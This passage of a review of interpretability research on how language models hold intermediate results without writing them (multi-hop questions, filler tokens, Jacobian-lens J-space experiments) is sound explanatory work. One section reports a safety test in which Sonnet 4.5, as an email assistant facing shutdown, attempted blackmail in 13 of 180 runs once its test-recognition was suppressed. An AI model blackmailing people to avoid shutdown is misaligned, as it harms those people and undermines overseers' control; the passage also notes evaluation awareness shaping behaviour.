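where $e_0$ is the starting entity, each $r_i$ is a relation such as "mother of", and $e_k$ is the answer. The entities in between are often called bridge entities. Take the prompt "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The starting entity is the song, the bridge is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother.

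Sohee Yang and colleagues studied prompts like this one in 2024. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises their finding that the models identified the singer internally, but that there was weaker evidence that they then used his identity to find his mother.

In the same year, Eden Biran and colleagues traced the two hops to different layers. Early layers identified the singer and later ones looked up the mother. A model that has stored both facts can still fail, because by the time it has identified the singer, the layers that could look up his mother may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting the vector from a late layer at an earlier one, so the network could process it again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

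This is the same problem as when the network computes 36 too late for its subtraction layers to use it. Writing "Stevie Wonder" would solve the problem without any patching.

### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

A stricter way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, first titled *The two-hop curse*) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and then asked two-hop questions about them. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. That success is good evidence that models can combine facts internally, since no document could have contained the answer. The difference between the two results also suggests that the way a model learned a fact affects whether it can use that fact in a chain.

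Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. The training data included biographies of everyone and, for some people, statements that linked two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

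A model trained on the biographies alone answered about 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding linked statements raised accuracy on two-hop questions the model hadn't practised to as much as 76% for the people who appeared in those statements. For everyone else, it stayed at 1–2% with each of the nine kinds of training data the researchers used. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for both groups.

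Linked statements that named the friend didn't help by themselves. Accuracy rose only when the training data included statements that left the friend out, as the test questions did. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. If so, a model may answer a two-hop question correctly without holding and then using a separate intermediate result.

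The largest model tested had only 774 million parameters, and it is unclear how far the result applies to a large model trained on ordinary text. Well-known facts appear in many combinations in such text, which may be why GPT-4o could complete a chain that included a natural fact but not a chain of two invented facts.

### More than two hops

Without any additional tokens, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5% right, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%, even with whichever prompt format suited it best. On four-hop questions, all models scored at or near the level of guessing.

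The difficulty depends on more than the number of hops. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it might need, so it only had to find matching entries. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Retrieving facts from the weights therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Models also did better when they could retrieve several facts in parallel and add them up than when each fact depended on the one before.

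Longer chains also complicate the idea that each hop has its place in the order of the layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for the entities inside GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four hops that the models had answered correctly. They took a vector from the run on a question, inserted it at a placeholder word in a different prompt, and checked which entity the model named. This technique is called Patchscopes. For Llama 3, the average first layer at which an entity became readable was as follows:

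| Hops | First bridge entity, read at the starting entity | Final answer, read at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, as expected. In four-hop questions, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge entity, which shouldn't happen if the model has to compute each entity from the previous one. Liu and colleagues think that the early layers recall many facts loosely related to the question, sometimes including the answer, and that later layers select from them. This early recall, which they compare to intuition, had more influence on the answer in the weaker model and in questions with more hops.

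Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, although the four-hop result held up when the researchers tried to filter out the noise. The questions also use real facts that may have appeared together in training, so some of the early answers could be shortcuts of the kind Yang and colleagues tried to exclude. Either way, a correct answer to a four-hop question is poor evidence that the model held three intermediate results in turn.

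### Filler tokens, from no benefit to a large one

Replacing the written reasoning with filler tokens keeps the positions but removes the content. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Claude models with dots and found no benefit. *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a forum post from the same year, came to a similar conclusion about GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. A meaningless string can't provide any information about the task, and someone replying to the post argued that filler could therefore at best be neutral. But the network can still use the additional positions to process information from the question.

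Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman pointed out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that the failures of existing models didn't show whether transformers were unable to use filler. They trained small transformers that did use it. But the training had to include written reasoning for the same task, and the network had to be able to split that reasoning into parts and compute them in parallel.

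Recent large models benefit from filler without such training. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 improved from 17% to 31% on the two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on the three-hop ones. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

Four-hop questions remained near chance. If Gemini lost 40% of its correct answers with each additional hop, it should still answer about 22% of four-hop questions correctly ($0.6^3 \approx 0.22$). This calculation is rough because the question types differ, but we would expect a sharper drop if filler adds positions but no layers.

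Brauer and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in open-weight models, which allowed them to look inside. They placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts added | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
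| Two-hop letter question | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Described below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Filler before the question didn't help at all, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than orderly ones. Both results are easier to explain if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question than if the unusual prompt makes it more careful.

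Unlike these two models, Kimi K2.5 had reinforcement learning for written reasoning. When the researchers blocked that reasoning, filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. The model could also write the filler itself. In the 71% of attempts where it followed the instructions, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after it wrote 25 dots, and 45.8% after it counted to 25.

### What the network computes behind the dots

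The equations are the most useful task for studying working memory, because the model has to compute every intermediate value itself. In one problem, the prompt gives bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, along with some irrelevant variables, and asks for 2 × cad − 29. The steps are

$$50 \to 100 \to 79 \to 158 \to 129$$

Apart from the 50, none of these numbers is in the prompt.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find them in the activations. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the step that normally converts the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities. If 79 gets a high probability, the vector probably represents 79. They did this at every dot across the upper half of DeepSeek V3's layers, subtracted the average over all problems and added up the scores. The table shows how often each value was among the five highest-scoring numbers when the model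 answered correctly.

| Value in the example | Where it comes from | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Given in the prompt | 22% |
| 100 | First multiplication | 42% |
| 79 | Value of the middle variable | 95% |
| 158 | Second multiplication | 86% |
| 129 | Final answer | 65% |

When the researchers compared the values with readings from a different problem, the rates fell below 2%. The layers they examined contained much more of what the model had worked out than of what it had read. The 50 could still be prominent in the lower layers, where the logit lens is less reliable.

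The lens can also show where some mistakes happen. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers incorrectly, the lens usually still showed both numbers but almost never their sum, so the model had usually retrieved the right numbers but failed to add them.

### Transplanting the cache

A readable value may have no influence on the answer. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two problems with the same arithmetic in the question but different values for the middle variable, each followed by 100 dots. Then they copied the cached keys and values at the dots, in every layer, from the first run (the donor) into the second, leaving the second question in place.

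Across 409 pairs, the transplant typically raised the donor's answer from about rank 236 to rank 15 among all tokens, ordered by how likely the model was to answer with them. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6%. On the simpler task of adding a number to one fact, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to 11, and the model gave it 13% of the time.

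So the cached content affects the answer but rarely determines it, which makes sense because the model can still attend to the original question, which conflicts with the transplanted values. Most of the changes produced an answer that was wrong for both problems. The cached content controls the answer much less than written names did in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, where patching the activations at a written name changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 77% of cases. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a written step may give later tokens a clearer value to retrieve.

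A more precise transplant shows that the model keeps different items at different positions. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers with 50 dots after the question, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The researchers paired problems that shared the second number and transplanted only the 12 positions where the first was readable. The donor's answer rose 65 places, versus 70 when they transplanted all 53 filler positions. Transplanting the other 41 positions raised it only 12 places and never made the model give the donor's answer.

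### Persistence without words

These results are good evidence that activations alone can satisfy criterion 1, persistence, since none of the dots expresses the intermediate result. The network must retrieve at least some of the content from positions it has already processed, because the first atomic number is clearest at the early dots, the sum appears only just before the answer, and changing the cache at just a few positions shifts the result. It could still recompute some of the content at each dot, since the dots attend to the question.

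The delay in these experiments is at most 100 dots, while written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. The model also has no other task during the dots. Brauer and colleagues leave open what a reasoning model computes internally when it is free to write, so it is unclear whether it would keep a result it has not written down in this way while writing about something else.

### Two layouts for the same calculation

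The same team also gave 500 systems of equations to DeepSeek V3 with no filler, with 25 filler dots and with written steps, and compared where the intermediate values appeared in each case.

Without filler, all the values appeared at the position just before the answer, with those from early steps in lower layers and those from late steps in higher ones. With dots, the values spread over many positions but kept this layer order, so in our example the 158 tended to appear in higher layers than the 79. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

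The difference arises because results in the activations can only move up through the layers, while a written value re-enters at the first layer. In this task, dots gave the model more capacity for the calculation it would have attempted in a single pass, but they didn't replace the written steps.

Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task and don't claim it shows that the model uses different algorithms. The logit lens also misses anything that doesn't correspond to a word or number in the vocabulary, such as a vague sense that one approach is promising.

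### The newest scores, and where they fall off

*To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which combined results from over 100 papers with tests of 14 models, found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On the exam questions in MMLU, models did almost as well without it, except when the question or the response contained an equals sign.

The newest models can do much more of this work without writing out their reasoning. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated most of Redwood Research's tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model was told to give its answer as the first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

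| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but it still did badly on puzzles in which many entries constrain one another. Filler sometimes helped. Counting to 500 raised its competition mathematics score by 12 percentage points, but shorter filler made it do worse on a test of strategic scheming.

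The post estimates that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Redwood Research's figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. Because the existing tests contain too few long tasks, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without the imaginary tests, the best-fit estimate was 2.5 hours. The scores on individual tests are more reliable than the overall estimate, which depends heavily on the assumed failures.

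Rohan Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* shows how accuracy falls as a chain gets longer. He wrote new questions, which makes it unlikely that Astra had seen them in training. One asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor, who has given his name to the airport of a certain city. Subramani then described the city less and less directly:

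| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra surely knows that Einstein was born in Ulm, but its accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it also had to retrieve this fact. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question.

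Astra's scores may not be a good guide to what ordinary transformers can do. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that the loops give it several chances to retrieve a fact from the same layers, but Raschka treats the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers*. If Astra runs the same layers repeatedly, it can partly avoid the difficulty that Biran and colleagues found, because a bridge entity identified late in one loop could still reach the layers that store the next fact.

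## Reading and altering the activations

Even if a researcher finds the 36 in a model's activations while the model works on the pen problem, the model may have reached 29 without using it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares an unused value to a scoreboard, which tracks a game but can be changed without affecting how the teams play.

Decoding a value shows only that the activations contain information about it. To test whether the model uses the value, researchers can change it and see whether the answer changes to match, as with edits to the text. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted values in the activations at filler dots, the new values shifted the answer but rarely determined it.

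### The Jacobian lens

The most extensive work of this kind is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to search several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for content that the models could put into words if needed.

The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used, produces mostly noise in the lower layers, where vectors aren't yet in the format of the last layer. The Jacobian lens translates the vector first. To build the translation for layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 texts:

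$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the effect of one number in the layer-$\ell$ vector on one number in the final vector. If an entry is 0.5, raising the first number by 0.01 raises the second by about 0.005. The lens multiplies a vector by this average table and then applies the model's usual last steps:

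$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ranking these scores gives a list of the words that this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in any one of them. The idea of a spider makes "8" more likely in a question about legs, but not in most other texts. The effect that remains after averaging is that the model is more likely to write "spider".

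Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the residual stream at each layer, called a lens vector. The J-space consists of all sums of a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Its contents make sense only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Below that range the readings are mostly noise, and above it they show the next token.

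The method that best predicts a model's output isn't the best one for finding its intermediate steps. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the output from each layer, tends to show the final answer early and skip the steps before it. On two-hop questions, removing the directions found by the Jacobian lens disturbed the output about twice as much as removing those found by the tuned lens or the logit lens.

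### Swapping one concept for another

The lens vectors also allow researchers to edit the activations. To replace "spider" with "ant", they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_{\text{spider}}\; v_{\text{ant}}]$ and calculate how much of each the activation $h$ contains. These amounts are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

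$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it now contains 1 and 5. Anything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. To remove a concept without replacing it, the researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along its lens vector.

One experiment distinguishes especially well between information that can be decoded from a model's activations and information the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations while the model processed a question about the passage.

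| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Judge whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks, but the swap changed only the first three answers. A researcher who had only decoded the word might have concluded that the model relied on it in every task. Continuing the passage also requires information about the language, but the model apparently gets it from outside the J-space.

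In another experiment, the line length entered the J-space only when the model was asked about it. The model read text with line breaks at a fixed width and had to track the line length to continue the text properly. During this task, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers there didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed the answer from F to S. This fits the part of criterion 2 on selective writing, since the question determined whether the count became available for other uses.

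### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

The model had nothing else to do during the filler dots. In a second task, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. When they applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly", the top reading was "orange" in a range of layers. In the last few layers, it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

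They also asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same point in "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in higher ones. Neither number was in the prompt or the copied text. The activations therefore contained an intermediate result and the answer while the model was writing about something else.

The model has limited control over this content. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task kept it out more effectively. The instruction also stays in the prompt, so the model could keep recomputing the seven. These are only readings, and they don't show that the model held one result from token to token.

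A test with injected thoughts gives better evidence of persistence. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message. When the model later had to name the thought, it usually gave the right word, which it had not written earlier in the reply.

The researchers had altered only the positions in the user's message, and the planted word appeared nowhere in the text, so it must have reached the reply through attention to the cached keys and values at those positions. A small group of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that retrieve information from earlier positions, seems to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of heads, the rate at which the model reported the planted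 thought fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it.

The experiment shows that J-space content can outlast the forward pass that produced it if later attention retrieves it. It doesn't show how often a model stores its own results this way, because the researchers inserted the thought themselves.

### Changing an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, which the text never mentions. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has. The experiment on mice was convincing for the same reason: the errors matched what the researchers had altered.

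They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, typically by about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the animal swap instead changed the answer directly, because the lens vector for "spider" happened to contain a little of "8", both swaps should work in the same layers.

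Most of the information about an intermediate concept lies outside the J-space, so the researchers also tested whether that larger part affects the model's answers. They estimated the model's full representation of each concept by averaging its activations over many prompts, then split the estimate into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part made up 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the relevant J-space content fixed.

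Arithmetic shows a value changing from step to step. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens found 21, 42 and 49 in that order as Opus 4.5's layers went up. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced two of these values with the same number:

- When 63 replaced the 42, the answer became 70, which is 63 + 7.
- When 63 replaced the 21, the answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

The later layers took the planted 63 and applied whichever operations were left. If the 63 had merely pushed the model towards a particular answer, it should have had the same effect in both places. The result is strong evidence for transformation (criterion 4) and causal control (criterion 5) within a single forward pass. However, the first addition seems to happen elsewhere, because swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect.

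The same content can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases. They worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of the 48 for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for the number words.

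### Twenty-five vectors, but far fewer items

About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers. Several vectors can belong to one idea, so this count alone doesn't show that the model has a large working memory by human standards. Gurnee and colleagues therefore had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which of the words were among the top 25 readings at each comma.

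When the list contained unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present in the J-space at any comma, counting every layer in the middle band, and only one or two at a single layer. The number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. When the list contained animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet. The J-space evidently contained the category "animals" rather than 80 separate memories. When the list switched to colours, the colours displaced most of the animals after a single word.

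Six is close to the human limit of about four, but it is a limit only on what the model has ready for use at one position. The missing words were still in the prompt and the cache, whereas a person who loses a word from working memory can't look it up. The experiment didn't test whether the model could recall those words, but the limit on what it can retrieve is probably much higher.

A test with two simultaneous tasks comes closer to the interference in criterion 3. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But when it had to think of citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the computed answer shared a token in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance. The competing task also weakened the calculation somewhat, as the answer appeared near the top of the readings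 in 72% of attempts, down from 95% when the model did only the arithmetic.

### Removing the J-space, with and without written steps

Swapping tests one concept at a time. To find out what the J-space does as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, across bands of layers of different widths. They kept vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still produce the word it was about to write.

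With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. The model also became much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. But it could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. The researchers called the preserved abilities "automatic" and the impaired ones "flexible", but they applied these labels partly after seeing the results.

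On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, removing the J-space did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This is the most important result for choosing between activations and text. The researchers interpret it to mean that the written steps hold information the J-space would otherwise have to hold. For example, if the model writes "3 × 12 = 36", it depends less on an internal representation of 36 when it later subtracts 7.

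Unlike the experiments that edit text, this one alters the activations and leaves the model free to write. It suggests that activations and written reasoning can both serve as working memory for the same problem, and that this role shifts from the activations to the text when the model is allowed to write. Similarly, a person distracted during mental arithmetic makes fewer mistakes if they have written down the carried digit.

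However, the method partly protects written steps. When the model is about to write "36", the researchers leave that token's lens vector alone because the token is a likely output. When the model has to answer directly, 36 is an intermediate value rather than a likely output, so they may remove its vector. This rule could explain some of the difference between the conditions. But it protects the 36 only where the model is likely to write it. At later positions, the model still has to retrieve the number while the researchers remove whatever is most active in the J-space.

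It can do so partly because a written 36 is fed back into the network below the band that the researchers altered, so an undamaged copy is available there. If the 36 is never written, it isn't fed back in this way.

A model that writes out its steps still needs its activations to use those steps, but it relies less on the small, readable part of the activations that carries unwritten steps. We also can't tell from one set of school problems how far writing replaces activations in a long and difficult proof, where the model may have to hold in its activations plans or doubts that it never writes down.

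### Activations that change the text

The activations also affect what the model writes in its reasoning, which makes the two harder to separate. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. In its written reasoning, the model identified the situation as a test in 71% of attempts, and it never tried to blackmail the executive in 180 attempts. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning in only 3% of attempts and tried blackmail in 13 of 180.

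One reading is that the model had silently recognised the test and that this recognition restrained it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers a simpler explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited replies. Removing the vectors may just stop the model from writing those words, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may behave differently afterwards. The edit would then affect the decision through the text rather than directly. Distinguishing the two explanations would require altering the activations while keeping the written reasoning fixed.

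Two transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 show that a result in the text doesn't always determine the model's answer. In the first, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The 491 presumably came from its own calculation. In the second, the model repeatedly derived the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, in its written reasoning, but it kept writing 48 and gave 48 as its final answer. These are single cases, not controlled experiments. But if the text were the only working memory, a result that the model had derived there so often should have determined its answer.

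### Layers and tokens in place of feedback loops

The J-space experiments take their design from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our awareness. We become aware of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version based on neurons with long connections, which are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex and a few other regions. It is a theory of conscious access and not of working memory as such, but the two overlap, because the theory holds that keeping an item active over a delay requires the workspace. (Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.)

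Feedback loops sustain the workspace in the brain, but a standard transformer has none within a forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the transformer's layers can stand in for these loops over short periods. For example, ten layers can do the same ten steps of processing that a loop does in ten rounds. Longer calculations have to go through the text the model writes.

They therefore suggest that writing and rereading tokens may be one way the model computes with its workspace. On this view, the text extends the process carried out in the activations rather than being an alternative to it. A person's workspace, by contrast, can keep developing a thought through feedback without the person putting it into words.

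The J-space also doesn't have to keep everything active, because attention can retrieve earlier content from the cache. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to activity-silent memory. The J-space would then correspond to the currently active content, and the cache to the silent trace. This fits the list experiment, where words disappeared from the readings but stayed in the cache.

### The reply of Dehaene and Naccache

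In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) welcome the J-space as a close counterpart of the workspace in their theory. They discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, and their questions led to some of the experiments.

They see the transformer's lack of autonomous recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. The brain's loops keep its workspace active without outside input, while a transformer only processes what it receives. They accept the stack of layers and the loop through the tokens as partial substitutes. The token loop connects the current J-space to earlier and later ones for as long as the model keeps writing.

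A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so the token loop matters more for it than for a chatbot that replies immediately. Its activity continues during that time without new input from the user.

Dehaene and Naccache also doubted at first that a space with 25 active concepts was as limited in capacity as the human workspace. They suspected that many of the 25 concepts were facets of one situation, and the list experiments later supported this. They now describe the content as a small number of coherent ideas, but think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

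Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether content enters the J-space all at once. In the brain, a faint stimulus either dies away or suddenly triggers widespread activity, which they call ignition. They fed the model blends of two words, such as the names of two countries. In the lower layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way up, where the J-space begins to carry content, they settled on one country or the other. This resembles Wang's ball rolling into one of two valleys, except that the settling happens across layers rather than over time.

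An experiment on suppression comes closest to what the prefrontal cortex is known for. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either France or a different country. Removing "France" from the lower part of the J-space band left the model able to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in holding back an automatic response.

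They also proposed a test of delay, based on trace conditioning, a form of learning. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people and animals can learn the connection without being aware of it. If a second or two separates the tone from the puff, they need awareness to learn it, according to Dehaene and Naccache. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested a version for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. For example, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river".

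In preliminary results, removing the J-space made it harder for the model to predict the last word after longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This is the nearest equivalent so far to the monkey's delay task, and it suggests that the activations correspond to working memory. But the model can still read "violin" in the prompt after the gap, whereas the monkey can't see the light after it goes out. The model may need the J-space to find the first word again or to connect it with the last one, without having kept it active in between. A closer test would use a first item that the model has to work out and never writes down.

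### What a list of words leaves out

The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for longer words by averaging the model's activations just before it would write them. They used this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from Russian to German. They couldn't do this with the first lens's vectors for the opening fragments of the names. However, like the tuned lens, the second lens sometimes skips to the answer.

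A more serious gap for a theory of working memory is binding, the assignment of items to roles. If the lens shows "36" and "7" during the pen problem, we still can't tell which number the model will subtract from which. PBWM solves this by storing items with different roles in separate stripes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the contents as a loose collection of concepts, and that the model may organise them in ways the lens can't detect. They also haven't found the mechanism that, like the input gate in PBWM, determines what enters the J-space.

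Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept in *External commentary* that the model has a special set of representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system. Some might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly affect each other. The representations' broad influence could also partly reflect how the researchers chose them, since the lens selects directions that influence future words. They also question the measured capacity, because the count would leave out concepts without a single-token name.

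If they are right, the J-space could be several small memories rather than one workspace. This would weaken the comparison with a global workspace more than the comparison with prefrontal working memory, since PBWM also divides its memory into separately controlled parts.

Nanda finds the evidence convincing and calls the underlying space a working memory for intermediate variables during a forward pass. He and two colleagues used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, to repeat parts of the work. They reproduced the multilingual results and found weaker versions of several others. But on two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, and their tests of arithmetic and rhyme planning failed.

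Nanda suggests that the two-hop questions were too easy. The vectors for France and Paris may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other, which would let the swap affect the answer without a second hop. He thinks the other failures could come from mistakes in the replication or from the weaker model. So the clearest J-space evidence that a model uses an unspoken step, and not just a concept related to the answer, still comes from Claude.

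## Finding the gate and what trains it

Gurnee and colleagues didn't find what lets a concept into the J-space. In the activations, attention is the obvious place to look for an input or output gate, because it controls how much of the cached content reaches the current token. In the written reasoning, the obvious place is the choice of the next token, since a result enters the text only if the model writes it.

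### A human gating task for a tiny transformer

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attention can learn to gate. It uses a text version of the coloured-frame task that Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank had given to people. Each step contains an instruction (Store or Ignore), a register (0 or 1) and a symbol. The model has to answer whether the symbol matches the one in that register. The new symbol then replaces the old one only if the instruction is Store.

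Suppose register 0 contains K and register 1 contains R:

| Input | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, register 0, T | Different | T | R |
| Ignore, register 1, T | Different | T | R |
| Store, register 1, T | Different | T | T |
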